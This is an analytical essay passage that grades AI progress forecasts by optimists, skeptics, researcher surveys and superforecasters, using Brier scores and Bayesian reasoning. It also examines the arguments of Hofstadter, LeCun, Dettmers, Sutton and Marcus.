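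A bigger problem is that every claim counts equally. Suppose a writer says in nine posts that chatbots still invent facts, and in a tenth that deep learning has stopped improving. He is right 90% of the time, but wrong about the claim people were arguing over. One commenter suggested linking claims into chains, so that a true claim earns less credit when its author uses it to support a false one. That design would be much better but also much harder to carry out, because someone would have to decide which conclusion each claim was meant to support.

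### What the optimists got wrong

The optimists' best-known forecasts have done badly. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, but it was not. On August 31, 2026, he predicted that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus has twice offered to bet him a million dollars, and Musk has not responded.

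In 2016 Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this a miss because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. That growth shows his advice was bad, but it doesn't test his claim about ability, since a hospital may keep its radiologists for many reasons. The claim about ability also failed on his five-year schedule, because systems matched specialists at some narrow jobs, such as reading mammograms, but not across the whole field. Even in 2025, general-purpose models did poorly on a set of 50 difficult scans, where radiologists gave the right diagnosis 83% of the time and GPT-5 30%.

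Andrew Ng, who had founded Google's deep learning team, was more careful. He wrote in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016 that any mental task most people finish in under a second could probably be left to AI, "either now or in the near future." His rule has held up well for recognizing faces or spoken words, but less well for seeing at a glance that a truck's load is sticking out into the road or that an object in a video has moved impossibly. It also misled people about longer tasks, because language models have since automated plenty of work that takes a person hours.

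By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the eleven forecasts it tracks, with one hit and four misses. The misses were Hinton's and Musk's forecasts, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei's, from March 2025, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* likewise found that the forecasts it checked mostly overestimated progress.

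Todd concluded the opposite in October 2026, that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. The two disagree largely because they looked at different people. As *2025 in AI predictions* itself points out, someone who collects famous predictions about next year will mostly find people who expect something dramatic. Todd looked mainly at surveys that asked everyone the same questions. He found company leaders only a little too optimistic, and suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen. That correction works fairly well for Amodei's predictions but much less well for Hinton's prediction about radiologists.

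### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, and she repeated the survey with 740 researchers in summer 2022. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the answers with events up to 2023. The table gives some of the median forecasts, along with later results in mathematics.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Reached |
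|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not yet |

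By 2023 the first group's forecasts looked very good, with six milestones predicted too early and six too late. The second group's looked much worse, because all nine of the milestones that AI had reached came sooner than the group expected, and some had already happened when they answered. ChatGPT met five of the nine three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

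Alexander suspects that the first group was partly lucky. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date became three years later, as if researchers were partly choosing a distance that sounded sensible. A forecast of "about six years away" was right in 2016 and badly wrong in 2022. The wording of the questions also affected the answers. In 2016, researchers gave a median of 2061 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when asked about automating every occupation.

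The mathematics forecasts have since worsened the 2016 group's record. They were 26 years too late on the Putnam and 40 years too late on theorems. Researchers' later forecasts were also too late. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, over a thousand researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. A proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, came less than two years later. Todd had given something like this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Researchers in the field were about as surprised as the skeptics were.

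### Superforecasters and trend-followers

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records at predicting events, usually in politics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and by 2025 it could check 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated language models' scores on three standard tests.

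Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than the public. But the typical individual did not beat simply predicting that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends. Predicting no change is in effect the skeptic's rule of thumb, and it does well on the price of hydrogen but very badly on AI benchmarks.

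People who followed AI closely and extrapolated its trends did better. In a survey conducted in late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people forecast AI developments for the coming year, and half expected human-level AI by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They slightly overestimated performance at fixing software bugs (88% forecast, 81% actual) and greatly underestimated performance in cybersecurity (62% forecast, 82% actual). They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

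In 2026, AI progressed faster than even trend-followers had forecast. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* reports that its author's mid-January forecast of METR's time horizon already looked too conservative by early March.

### How confidence changes the ranking

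Counting hits and misses ignores how sure people were. For example, the one hit in the AI Forecast Ledger is credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky for his disagreement with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about the International Mathematical Olympiad, recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano put the chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 at under 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at over 16%. Yudkowsky was closer, but his estimate did not commit him to the view that a gold medal was likely.

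The Brier score takes confidence into account. For N yes-or-no questions it is

B = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose two people each make ten predictions:

| Forecaster | Right | Confidence each time | Calculation | Brier score |
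|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 7 of 10 | 99% | (7 × 0.01² + 3 × 0.99²) / 10 | 0.294 |
| Ben | 6 of 10 | 60% | (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 | 0.240 |

Ada is right more often, but Ben gets the better score because he was realistic about how little he knew. Ada would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

The same formula separates the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups on its four AI questions. These are the average probabilities each group gave to what actually happened:

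| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Brier score from these averages | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Both groups thought all four outcomes unlikely, so a simple count of correct forecasts would give each group zero out of four. The experts' forecasts were closer because they doubted the outcomes less strongly. But four questions about one fast-moving field are a small sample, and a single surprise about AI probably explains all four misses.

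Most of Marcus's predictions can't be scored this way because he rarely gives a probability. Brundage's can be scored roughly if we assume he accepted the bet at the lowest confidence that made it worthwhile, 91%. He will then score about 0.83 if he loses and 0.01 if he wins. The Metaculus forecasters, at 17%, will score 0.03 if he loses and 0.69 if he wins.

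## Which reasoning errors lay behind the failed forecasts?

Most of the failed forecasts started from accurate observations. For example, GPT-2 did get simple sums wrong, and neurons are complicated. The mistake was usually to conclude from such observations that machines would never do something, or would not do it for a very long time.

### Seven errors

| Error | Logical form | Case |
|---|---|---|
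| Taking a feature of brains for a requirement | Brains do T and have P, so anything that does T needs P | Świechowski on data |
| Treating the cost of a copy as the least cost | Copying a brain takes C operations, so matching it takes at least C | Dettmers's estimate |
| Judging an approach by one system | This year's system fails at T, so its whole approach will | Marcus on GPT-2 |
| Carrying small results over to large networks | Small networks can't do T, so large ones can't | The identity-function experiment |
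| Assuming there is only one route | People do T by means of M, so nothing can do T without M | Winograd schemas |
| Sliding between doing and understanding | The system doesn't understand T, so it can't do T | The octopus argument |
| Changing the test after a pass | Passing would show A, but a machine has passed, so passing never showed A | Brooks on driverless taxis |

Except for those that relied on changing the test, these arguments would each be valid with one more premise, such as that nothing can do the task without P. But that premise was usually what was in dispute.

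Some authors were more careful than the table suggests. Świechowski limited his point about data to deep networks in their current state, so reading it as a forecast is uncharitable. Anyone who infers what AI requires from how the brain works has to answer Kokotajlo's argument that evolution would have produced an intricate brain whether or not intelligence required one. Dettmers saw this gap in his own reasoning and tried to fill it. His logic was sound, but it relied on the weak premise that evolution must have tuned the brain too tightly for anyone to beat.

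Marcus wrote that GPT-2's approach had failed "so far", not that it would never work. Still, he plainly meant one model's failures to count against a whole approach, and they were weak evidence. He did overreach with the identity function, because he generalized from one network design, in several sizes, to every network that learns by backpropagation.

The Winograd challenge rested on the assumption that there was only one route to solving it, as its designers later acknowledged. Bender and Koller are a harder case. They argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning and predicted that it would therefore fail at certain tasks, which is a good way to test a theory. The error comes when the prediction fails and a defender replies that the model still doesn't understand, as if the argument had never been about what it could do.

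### What Hofstadter assumed

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, made several of these errors and later explained what he had been assuming. His 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, about minds, mathematics and self-reference, drew many people into AI. He regards the brain as a machine, so he never thought machine intelligence was impossible. But he expected machines to gain the mind's abilities together rather than separately. In 1979 he speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

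In January 2018 Hofstadter wrote an essay for The Atlantic about Google Translate, which had recently switched to deep learning (text in ArtsJournal's *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, 2018). His first test described a couple who own two of everything, including his car and her car. The French word for "his" or "her" depends on the gender of the thing owned, so the program wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture", which loses the distinction between his and hers. A German passage said that female scholars were out of the question at the university, but the program wrote that "scientists did not question anyway". In a Chinese memoir, it turned a man who supervised graduate students into a graduate student. Hofstadter said he had not picked hard passages, and that nearly every paragraph he tried from the books he was reading produced blunders.

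So far these were fair observations about one program. Then a friend suggested that a million or a billion times as much data might fix it, and Hofstadter answered that even much bigger databases "won't turn the trick". His argument was roughly this:

1. Translating well takes understanding.
2. Understanding takes ideas, of the kind that people get from experience.
3. A network trained on text only relates words to other words.
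4. So no amount of text will make such a network translate well.

The blunders fit this argument and its rival equally well, because a program that could learn to translate from text but had not yet learned enough would have made them too.

The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit (2018), in *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI*, disputed the first two steps. Hofstadter had described letting ideas "slosh back and forth" in his mind before writing anything in the second language. Shallit asked for proof that this is the only way to translate wonderfully, and pointed out that he could translate a passage about war without having been in one. A commenter replied that Hofstadter was asking how intelligent the translator was, not whether it used a human method. That is a fair reading of much of the essay, but Hofstadter also wrote that machines would succeed with jokes, poems and novels "only when"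 they were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people, which assumes there is only one way to translate such works well.

By June 2022 Hofstadter was more impressed. In an Economist article, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, he wrote that networks now translate "complex, highly idiomatic passages in a split second". The networks still learned mainly from text, so his forecast has failed for ordinary prose, although both their design and the amount of data had changed.

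The article was mostly about GPT-3. Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender had asked it when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. It also answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless" because, in his view, GPT-3 was unaware of its own ignorance, and he concluded that there were no concepts behind the answers.

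GPT-3 may have been able to detect nonsense questions even when it answered them as if they were real. The LessWrong post *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* reports that GPT-3 reliably separated Hofstadter's nonsense from real questions when the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real". The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski reports much the same result, in slides on the National Academies website, with a prompt that told GPT-3 to reply "Nonsense".

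One commenter on the post thought the warning gave too much away, and guessed at some numbers. Without a warning, GPT-3 might start out thinking there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a question is nonsense. With one, it might start at 1 in 3. To become 80% sure, which is odds of 4 to 1, it has to multiply its starting odds by

4 ÷ (1/2) = 8 with the warning

4 ÷ (1/9,999) ≈ 40,000 without it

A crude clue, such as "Obama" and "prime number" appearing in the same sentence, might account for a factor of 8 but surely not 40,000. Another commenter found that GPT-3, when given the warning, also dismissed some real questions as nonsense, including one about President Warren Harding's great-grandparents. So Hofstadter was right that GPT-3's grasp was poor, but wrong to treat its bluffing as proof that it had no concepts at all. He had allowed that a network that could also see, hear and act might learn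 to recognize absurd questions. According to the comments, ChatGPT, released that November, got his examples right without a warning, even though it worked only with text.

Doug Hofstadter told Amy Jo Kim, in a podcast interview posted in June 2023, that everything he used to believe was being overturned. When he learned to program, around 1960, a single typing error would ruin a program, and he came to see AI as the art of making rigid systems behave fluidly. He thought machines would take hundreds of years to come anywhere near human level, and never imagined they would pass it. He would not have believed that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction. He had also thought the mind "impenetrably complex", but now suspected it was less so.

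He believed computers were rigid because he assumed that software that learns would have the same faults as hand-written programs. The mistake is surprising because, in his own account of the mind, fluid thought arises from mindless parts that follow rules.

The belief about one-way networks rested on a faulty inference that thinking requires loops because brains are full of them. It was also only half right about the networks. Signals travel one way through a transformer while it picks a word, but the transformer then reads that word back along with the earlier ones. Readers of *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a post that excerpts the interview, compared this to writing down your thoughts and rereading them. Language models therefore don't prove that thinking can do without loops, since a loop through the written text may be enough.

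Readers had taken a stronger claim from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that the secret of intelligence lies in self-reference, or "strange loops". Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, says he was one of those readers and that the idea should now be given up. Nobody had to build self-reference into language models, which learned to talk about themselves the same way they learned to talk about plate tectonics. He grants that a loop might have emerged in training, and that the book never said engineers would have to put one in. But he doubts that anyone who hadn't grown up reading the book would find it useful to think about the models in terms of such loops. By 2022, however, Hofstadter was using the strange loop to explain consciousness, which Aaronson agrees is still a mystery.

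Hofstadter kept his long-held standard for meaning, which was that symbols mean something if they keep track of things in the world consistently over a long time. In 2023 he said that the words of language models were doing this a great deal, and that if there was meaning, there must also be ideas and some thinking. He accepted what his own standard implied, as Pearl did when he reconsidered his proof after seeing what text contains.

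Hofstadter's change of mind was only partial. That summer he still called it "a deep mistake" to think of systems with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities, as The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) reports. In a later letter, which Marcus reprinted in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, he told a reader that chatbots' talk about their own consciousness was glib and that he saw no "genuine thinking" in it. The warning about reliability is consistent with the interview, but the letter is harder to reconcile with it. In the letter, however, he was judging many excited emails about conscious machines, not whether the models can translate or prove theorems.

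### Errors on the other side

Enthusiasts often conclude that a machine that passes a test has the ability the test samples, because people who pass it have that ability. But exams for people rely on human abilities going together. Someone who can explain the rules of the road can nearly always see a truck, while a machine might be able to do only one of these.

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from people who knew the answers. The commenter intenex came close to this error by calling an ARC-AGI-3 result probably "effectively AGI". The warning applies much less to a proof of an open problem, because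 proving theorems is itself the ability in question.

A related mistake is to ignore test questions that have leaked into the training data. Suppose a model gets a share a of fresh questions right, a share c of the test has leaked, and the model gets every leaked question right. Then

score = c + (1 − c) · a

If a model can answer half of the fresh questions and a fifth of the test has leaked into its training data, it scores 60% instead of 50%. For leakage alone to raise its score to 90%, 80% of the test would have to leak. Leaks can therefore easily change which of two closely matched models scores higher, but a skeptic who blames them for a huge jump needs evidence of a huge leak. It was easy to make this error about GPT-4's perfect score on fifteen well-known questions that Marcus had used against earlier models, though some readers suspected a leak at once.

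Readers can also easily mistake a skeptic's observation that a system doesn't do T for a forecast that no such system ever will. Longreads introduced Hofstadter's essay in *Translation Is Messy* (2018), under a headline claiming that Google Translate "will never be very good at it". Hofstadter had written that there was "no fundamental reason" why machines might not someday translate even poems superbly. Critics of Marcus make the same mistake when they leave out his "thus far". Skeptics do invite this misreading, though, when they go straight from listing faults to advising what the field should fund.

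Then there is the habit of quoting whatever has aged worst. Shallit enjoyed a New York Times article against flying machines that appeared on October 9, 1903, 69 days before the Wright brothers flew. He didn't rest his case on it, but people often use such quotations as if they were evidence. Hardly anyone collects the articles that doubted machines which never worked. And if someone makes 100 independent predictions, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is

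1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.997%

An embarrassing quotation may therefore show little more than that the person quoted has written a lot. This also applies to Hinton's remark about radiologists, which skeptics often quote. It is fairer to score all of a person's predictions, or the claims their argument depended on.

### When is a new test fair?

Skeptics who are accused of moving the goalposts often reply that the old test proved too easy. This defence is better than it sounds, because failing a test can be stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose a system with common sense passes some test 95% of the time, and a system without it passes 60% of the time by using shortcuts. A pass then multiplies the odds that the system has common sense by 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. A failure divides them by 0.40 / 0.05, which is 8. So it can be consistent to say that GPT-2's failures showed a lack of common sense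 and that a later model's success is only weak evidence of it.

Anyone who says that a machine passed a test without common sense has to give up the claim that passing it requires common sense. They also need to explain what was wrong with the test in a way that others can check, for example by showing that rewording the questions makes scores collapse.

A workable rule is that a new test is legitimate if the person proposing it accepts that their old prediction failed and says, before any machine takes the test, what result would change their mind. It is a retreat if they save the old prediction by redefining a word in it, or if no score on the new test would satisfy them.

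Chollet followed this rule well. He called o3's result on his puzzles a genuine breakthrough, then published a forecast of the model's score on the next version. Kocijan and colleagues also followed it fairly well. They put the word "defeat" in their title and admitted what they had expected, but they set no passing score for the tests they suggested as replacements.

Hofstadter's record is mixed. After Deep Blue's victory he wrote that chess was more mechanical than people had realized, so he thought less of chess as a test of intelligence but kept his view of intelligence itself. By 2014 he was telling Google engineers that he had been "dead wrong" about chess. In the 2018 essay he said he would concede if a translation program wrote its own novel in witty rhyming verse, a strange condition because few human translators could meet it. He changed his mind before any program had done so.

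Brooks made the worst error, using "driverless" inconsistently. A taxi that gets remote help doesn't count as driverless in his 2032 prediction, but it can in his 50-city prediction. Either definition would be reasonable if he used it for both.

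## How much weight should skeptical arguments get today?

Many forecasts that deep learning would stall have failed, but the next one is still worth reading. Anyone who assumes it must be wrong because the earlier ones were is inferring a lasting pattern from a run of failures, which is what critics accuse the skeptics of doing.

### What a bad record shows

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is a rough way to turn a record into a probability. If a kind of argument has been right s times out of n, and you had no opinion of it beforehand, the chance that the next one is right is

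(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose five arguments of the form "language models lack X, so they will never do Y" have been clearly tested and all have failed. Laplace's rule of succession gives the sixth a 1/7 chance, or 14%, of being right. But a fairly small group of people made most of these arguments, and they read and cited one another. If the five failures were really one shared mistake, they count as one failure, and the sixth argument's chance rises to 1/3, or 33%. The right figure is probably in between.

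Skeptics could be wrong many times before deep learning reached a real limit. If it were going to stall in 2029, a skeptic who had predicted every year since 2012 that it would stall within the year would have been wrong fifteen times by the end of 2026, just as he would if there were no limit. He gives the same warning whether or not a stall is near, so the warning has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is not evidence either way. The sensible response is to ignore it and look at other evidence, not to treat it as a sign that progress will continue.

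A bad record also doesn't make a person's argument false. Guerzhoy found the gap in van Rooij's theorem by reading the proof, without relying on her record. Pearl's theorem about observational data is still correct, although the forecast he drew from it was wrong. A record matters more when readers can't check the argument themselves. Few people can judge how much room computer chips have left to improve, so when an expert says "almost none", that expert's past forecasts are some of the best evidence they have.

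### Four questions for a new argument

1. How strong is the claim? "Impossible" needs much more support than "not dependably".
2. Is the missing property necessary for the task, and will it stay hard to supply? These are Kokotajlo's two conditions.
3. Has anyone measured the property over time? If it is improving, the skeptic needs a reason for the improvement to stop.
4. What result, by what date, would show that the author was wrong?

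The strength of a claim determines what counts as evidence for it. For example, one skeptic might say that AI can't settle an insurance claim from start to finish. Another might say that it can, but gets only 80% of cases right, while the company selling the system says 99.5%. You start out 50% confident that each skeptic is right, then watch the system settle one case correctly.

The chance of seeing this was perhaps 1% if AI can't do the job, allowing for a fluke, and perhaps 50% if it can. The likelihood ratio is 0.01 / 0.50, or 1 to 50, so your confidence in the first skeptic drops to 2%. For the second skeptic the ratio is 0.80 / 0.995, or about 0.8, so your confidence drops only to 45%.

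| What you see | Confidence that AI can't do it | Confidence that it gets only 80% right |
|---|---|---|
| One success | 2% | 45% |
| One failure | 66% | 98% |
| Twenty successes in a row | Almost 0% | 1% |

If a case is picked at random, a single failure is very strong evidence against a claim of 99.5% reliability, but only weak evidence that AI can't do the job. A failure found by searching for mistakes is not strong evidence against the claim, because even a system that is 99.5% reliable should make about five mistakes in a thousand cases.

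### Dettmers on the limits of chips

Tim Dettmers, who once put the brain's computation at 10²¹ operations a second, now builds AI agents, as Dettmers describes in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026). That January he also wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. He disclosed that AI had written over 95% of his December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Its main argument goes like this:

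1. A chip has to move data to the place where it computes. As transistors shrink, arithmetic gets cheaper, but moving data becomes relatively more expensive.
2. Since about 2018, chips have improved mainly through features that work only once, such as less precise arithmetic and faster memory. Designers have nearly run out of these, and better ways of connecting chips will run out in 2026 or 2027.
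3. Steady progress in AI takes exponentially more computation. Better chips used to cover the cost.
4. So there are "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

Dettmers adds that true AGI would have to do physical work, for which training data is too expensive to collect. He thinks superintelligence is a fantasy because a machine that improved itself would face the same rising costs.

Dettmers's title is a claim of impossibility, but his argument for it depends on a date. He is an expert on low-precision arithmetic, and his finding that going below 4 bits involves trade-offs is well supported. His claim that chips stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018 is harder to accept. Nvidia's V100 chip of 2017 performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 300 watts. The B200, announced in 2024, performs about 2,250 trillion on about 1,000 watts. It is 18 times as fast at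 the same precision but costs only several times as much. Dettmers can reply that one-off features explain the gain, but if engineers find a new one every few years, that is a trend, and he has to show that they won't find another.

Better software can also stand in for better chips. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate a tenfold saving takes

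8 months × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

even if chips never improve again. Dettmers's own work is a small example. He raised a small open model's score on a test of fixing software bugs from 0% to 24%, almost level with GPT-4o, largely by having software repair the model's copying errors when it called its tools. His team's later agent learned from a larger model's output, though, so it doesn't show that the best models can improve without more computation.

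Marcus's point about money is stronger. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) cites a report that the Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop. Two more tenfold increases would bring that to a trillion dollars, so spending can't keep growing at that rate for long.

Dettmers gave a similar warning in 2021, which has already proved wrong. His new forecast covers two years and ends in December 2027. In the first year, time horizons and Epoch's index both rose faster than before. The forecast could still prove right, but the evidence so far is against it.

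### LeCun on text and the physical world

Yann LeCun makes his case with a sum, reported by 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, an article on the Chinese site DoNews. He compares the text that trains a large model with what a child has seen by the age of four:

Text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 90 terabytes

Sight: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

In a few years, a person takes in about as much raw data through sight as there is in nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes from this that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

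LeCun's arithmetic is right, but it doesn't support "never". What the eye sees changes little from one moment to the next, so a terabyte of visual data probably contains much less new information than a terabyte of text. People born blind miss nearly all of this data and still reach human-level intelligence. They do have touch and hearing, so LeCun could be right that some contact with the physical world is necessary, but the amount of data doesn't show that.

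He has also made this kind of argument before and been wrong. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, ChatGPT could answer such questions.

LeCun now concedes much more. At Davos in January, he said that language models can write code and pass the bar exam, and that they succeed "because language is easy" (Fortune, 2026). In Seoul in October, he said they were very good at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable (凤凰网, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). His evidence against them is that nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. The teenager has already spent about sixteen years seeing and moving, but the gap is still large.

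His remedy is a learned world model, which predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. A robot with a good one could predict the results of several ways to lift a full glass and choose one that spills nothing. In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he called the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence "complete BS". He has a stake in being right, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to try the alternative.

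Robots probably do need something like a world model, but it is much less clear that they can't get one by extending a language model. Physical Intelligence built its household robots on a model already trained on text and images, and those robots tidied homes they had never seen. LeCun's argument deserves little weight for work on a computer. It still deserves considerable weight for physical work, because home robots are far behind and models recently scored no better than chance at spotting impossible events in complicated videos. He has not named a date, but a fair test would be whether a robot can do ordinary housework in unfamiliar homes by the end of 2030, and whether the first robot to do so was developed from a language model.

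### Do models learn on the job?

Richard Sutton raised a different objection in a 2025 interview with Patel, arguing that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, he added that the models' connection strengths never change once people start using them. He and Javed, his co-founder at the new company Oak Lab, base this objection on what they call the big world hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the world is vastly more complicated than any mind in it, so every mind has to use crude approximations and keep adjusting them to whatever part of the world it is in.

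Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) make much the same complaint in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They write that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*", because human engineers do the learning for them by choosing new data and training a new version. They propose, but have not yet built, a system that learns by watching and by acting, with a controller that switches between the two as a toddler does with a new toy.

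Their description of current models is nearly right. Javed names two exceptions, the Tab and Composer models in the programming tool Cursor, which change with use. The company collects data from many users and then updates the model in one batch. Javed thinks this is inefficient because nobody can teach their own copy something specific.

Updating a model after every example would be simpler, but it damages what the model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls it "totally curable". Ordinary backpropagation uses the same step size η for every connection, while he would have the network learn a separate one for each connection i:

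wᵢ ← wᵢ − ηᵢ · (∂E/∂wᵢ)

Most of these step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only the few connections that need to change. He would also keep adding new units with random connections, because a network trained for a long time loses the variety it started with. Javed says developers would have to train a new model from scratch this way. Sutton hopes to show that it works within a couple of years.

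If Sutton is right about the cure, neural networks may soon be able to keep learning, which weakens the case against them in general. Some very hard work also doesn't require this ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved Knuth's problem with fixed connections, though Sutton finds it weird to expect PhD-level expertise from something that has stopped learning. DeepMind's MuZero learned a model of its world and planned with it for board games in 2019, contrary to Sutton's claim that nobody in the field had a system that did this. Javed's narrower claim, that no system plans with abstractions it discovered itself, is easier to defend.

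Models can also learn within a task by keeping notes and earlier reasoning in their context, as GPT-6 Astra did when it worked out games that came without instructions. But a model that can take in a million tokens has room for only about 750,000 words, or 83 hours of speech at 150 words a minute. That is about two weeks of full-time work, after which a new employee is often still learning the job. Beyond that point, the model has to summarize or discard something.

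The argument deserves moderate weight for long jobs that depend on local knowledge, and little for self-contained problems. The obvious test is to give a model the same job for six months, without engineers retraining it, and see whether it makes fewer mistakes in the last month than in the first.

### Marcus on reliability

Marcus's current case is milder than his earlier ones. In November 2026 he wrote that there is "an argument that things are improving", but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions being invested. He said the systems were still poor at following instructions. He also admitted he had got some things wrong, chiefly how long high valuations would last. A year earlier, he had blamed disappointing results on unreliable technology in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he traced the unreliability to neural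 networks' long-standing trouble generalizing beyond their training examples.

There is good evidence that models are unreliable. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) reported that checking models' answers can take as much time as the models save. Even specialists miss errors. A book about how AI reshapes reality contained invented or misattributed quotes, and a reporter covering AI lost his job for publishing quotes that a model had made up.

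Dettmers found the same drawback in his own work, although he is far more enthusiastic about agents. He spent over 100 hours building an agent to handle his email, but when he timed both methods, replying by hand in Gmail was faster. Reading a message and replying by hand took him about 90 seconds. With the agent, he needed 10 to 30 seconds to find and read a draft and about another minute to edit it.

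Marcus's warnings about reliability have a good record, unlike his arguments about what deep learning can't do, so a new warning deserves more weight at the outset. But he rarely says how reliable a system must be. His 2024 list of things he doubted AI would do by the end of 2025 mixed abilities, such as riding a mountain bike on forest trails, with tasks that depend on reliability, such as writing legal briefs without inventing cases. The two kinds need different tests. A usable prediction about legal briefs would give an error rate that models will still exceed, on a random sample of briefs, on a stated date.

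Reliability is also improving. GPT-6 could do 70-minute tasks with 80% success. If that task length doubles every 110 days, as the length for 50% success has been doing, it will reach a full working day in about ten months. But many jobs need 99% success, and the last few percentage points may not come at the same pace.

Some of what Marcus wrote in November deserves no weight as it stands. He said nobody would be surprised if AI-written code had caused a large Microsoft outage, but he gave no evidence that it had. Falling share prices are also poor evidence about what models can do. A company can lose money on a very capable product if its competitors sell something similar for less.

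### What researchers believe about scaling

The survey that skeptics cite most comes from a 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to a LessWrong post by van der Weij, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked in academia and 19% in companies. The Decoder reports that the panel's 24 researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, saw weaknesses in long-term planning, continuous learning, memory for past events and causal reasoning.

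Seventy-six percent is a large majority, but people with very different opinions could give the same answer. A researcher who thinks AGI is a century away would answer "unlikely", and so would one who expects it in 2030 after one more idea as important as reasoning models. We can therefore infer little about timing from the result. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach, since reasoning models were only just appearing when the panel did its work. Half the forecasters surveyed in late 2024 and early 2025 expected human-level AI by 2030, and someone could consistently agree with both them and the 76 percent.

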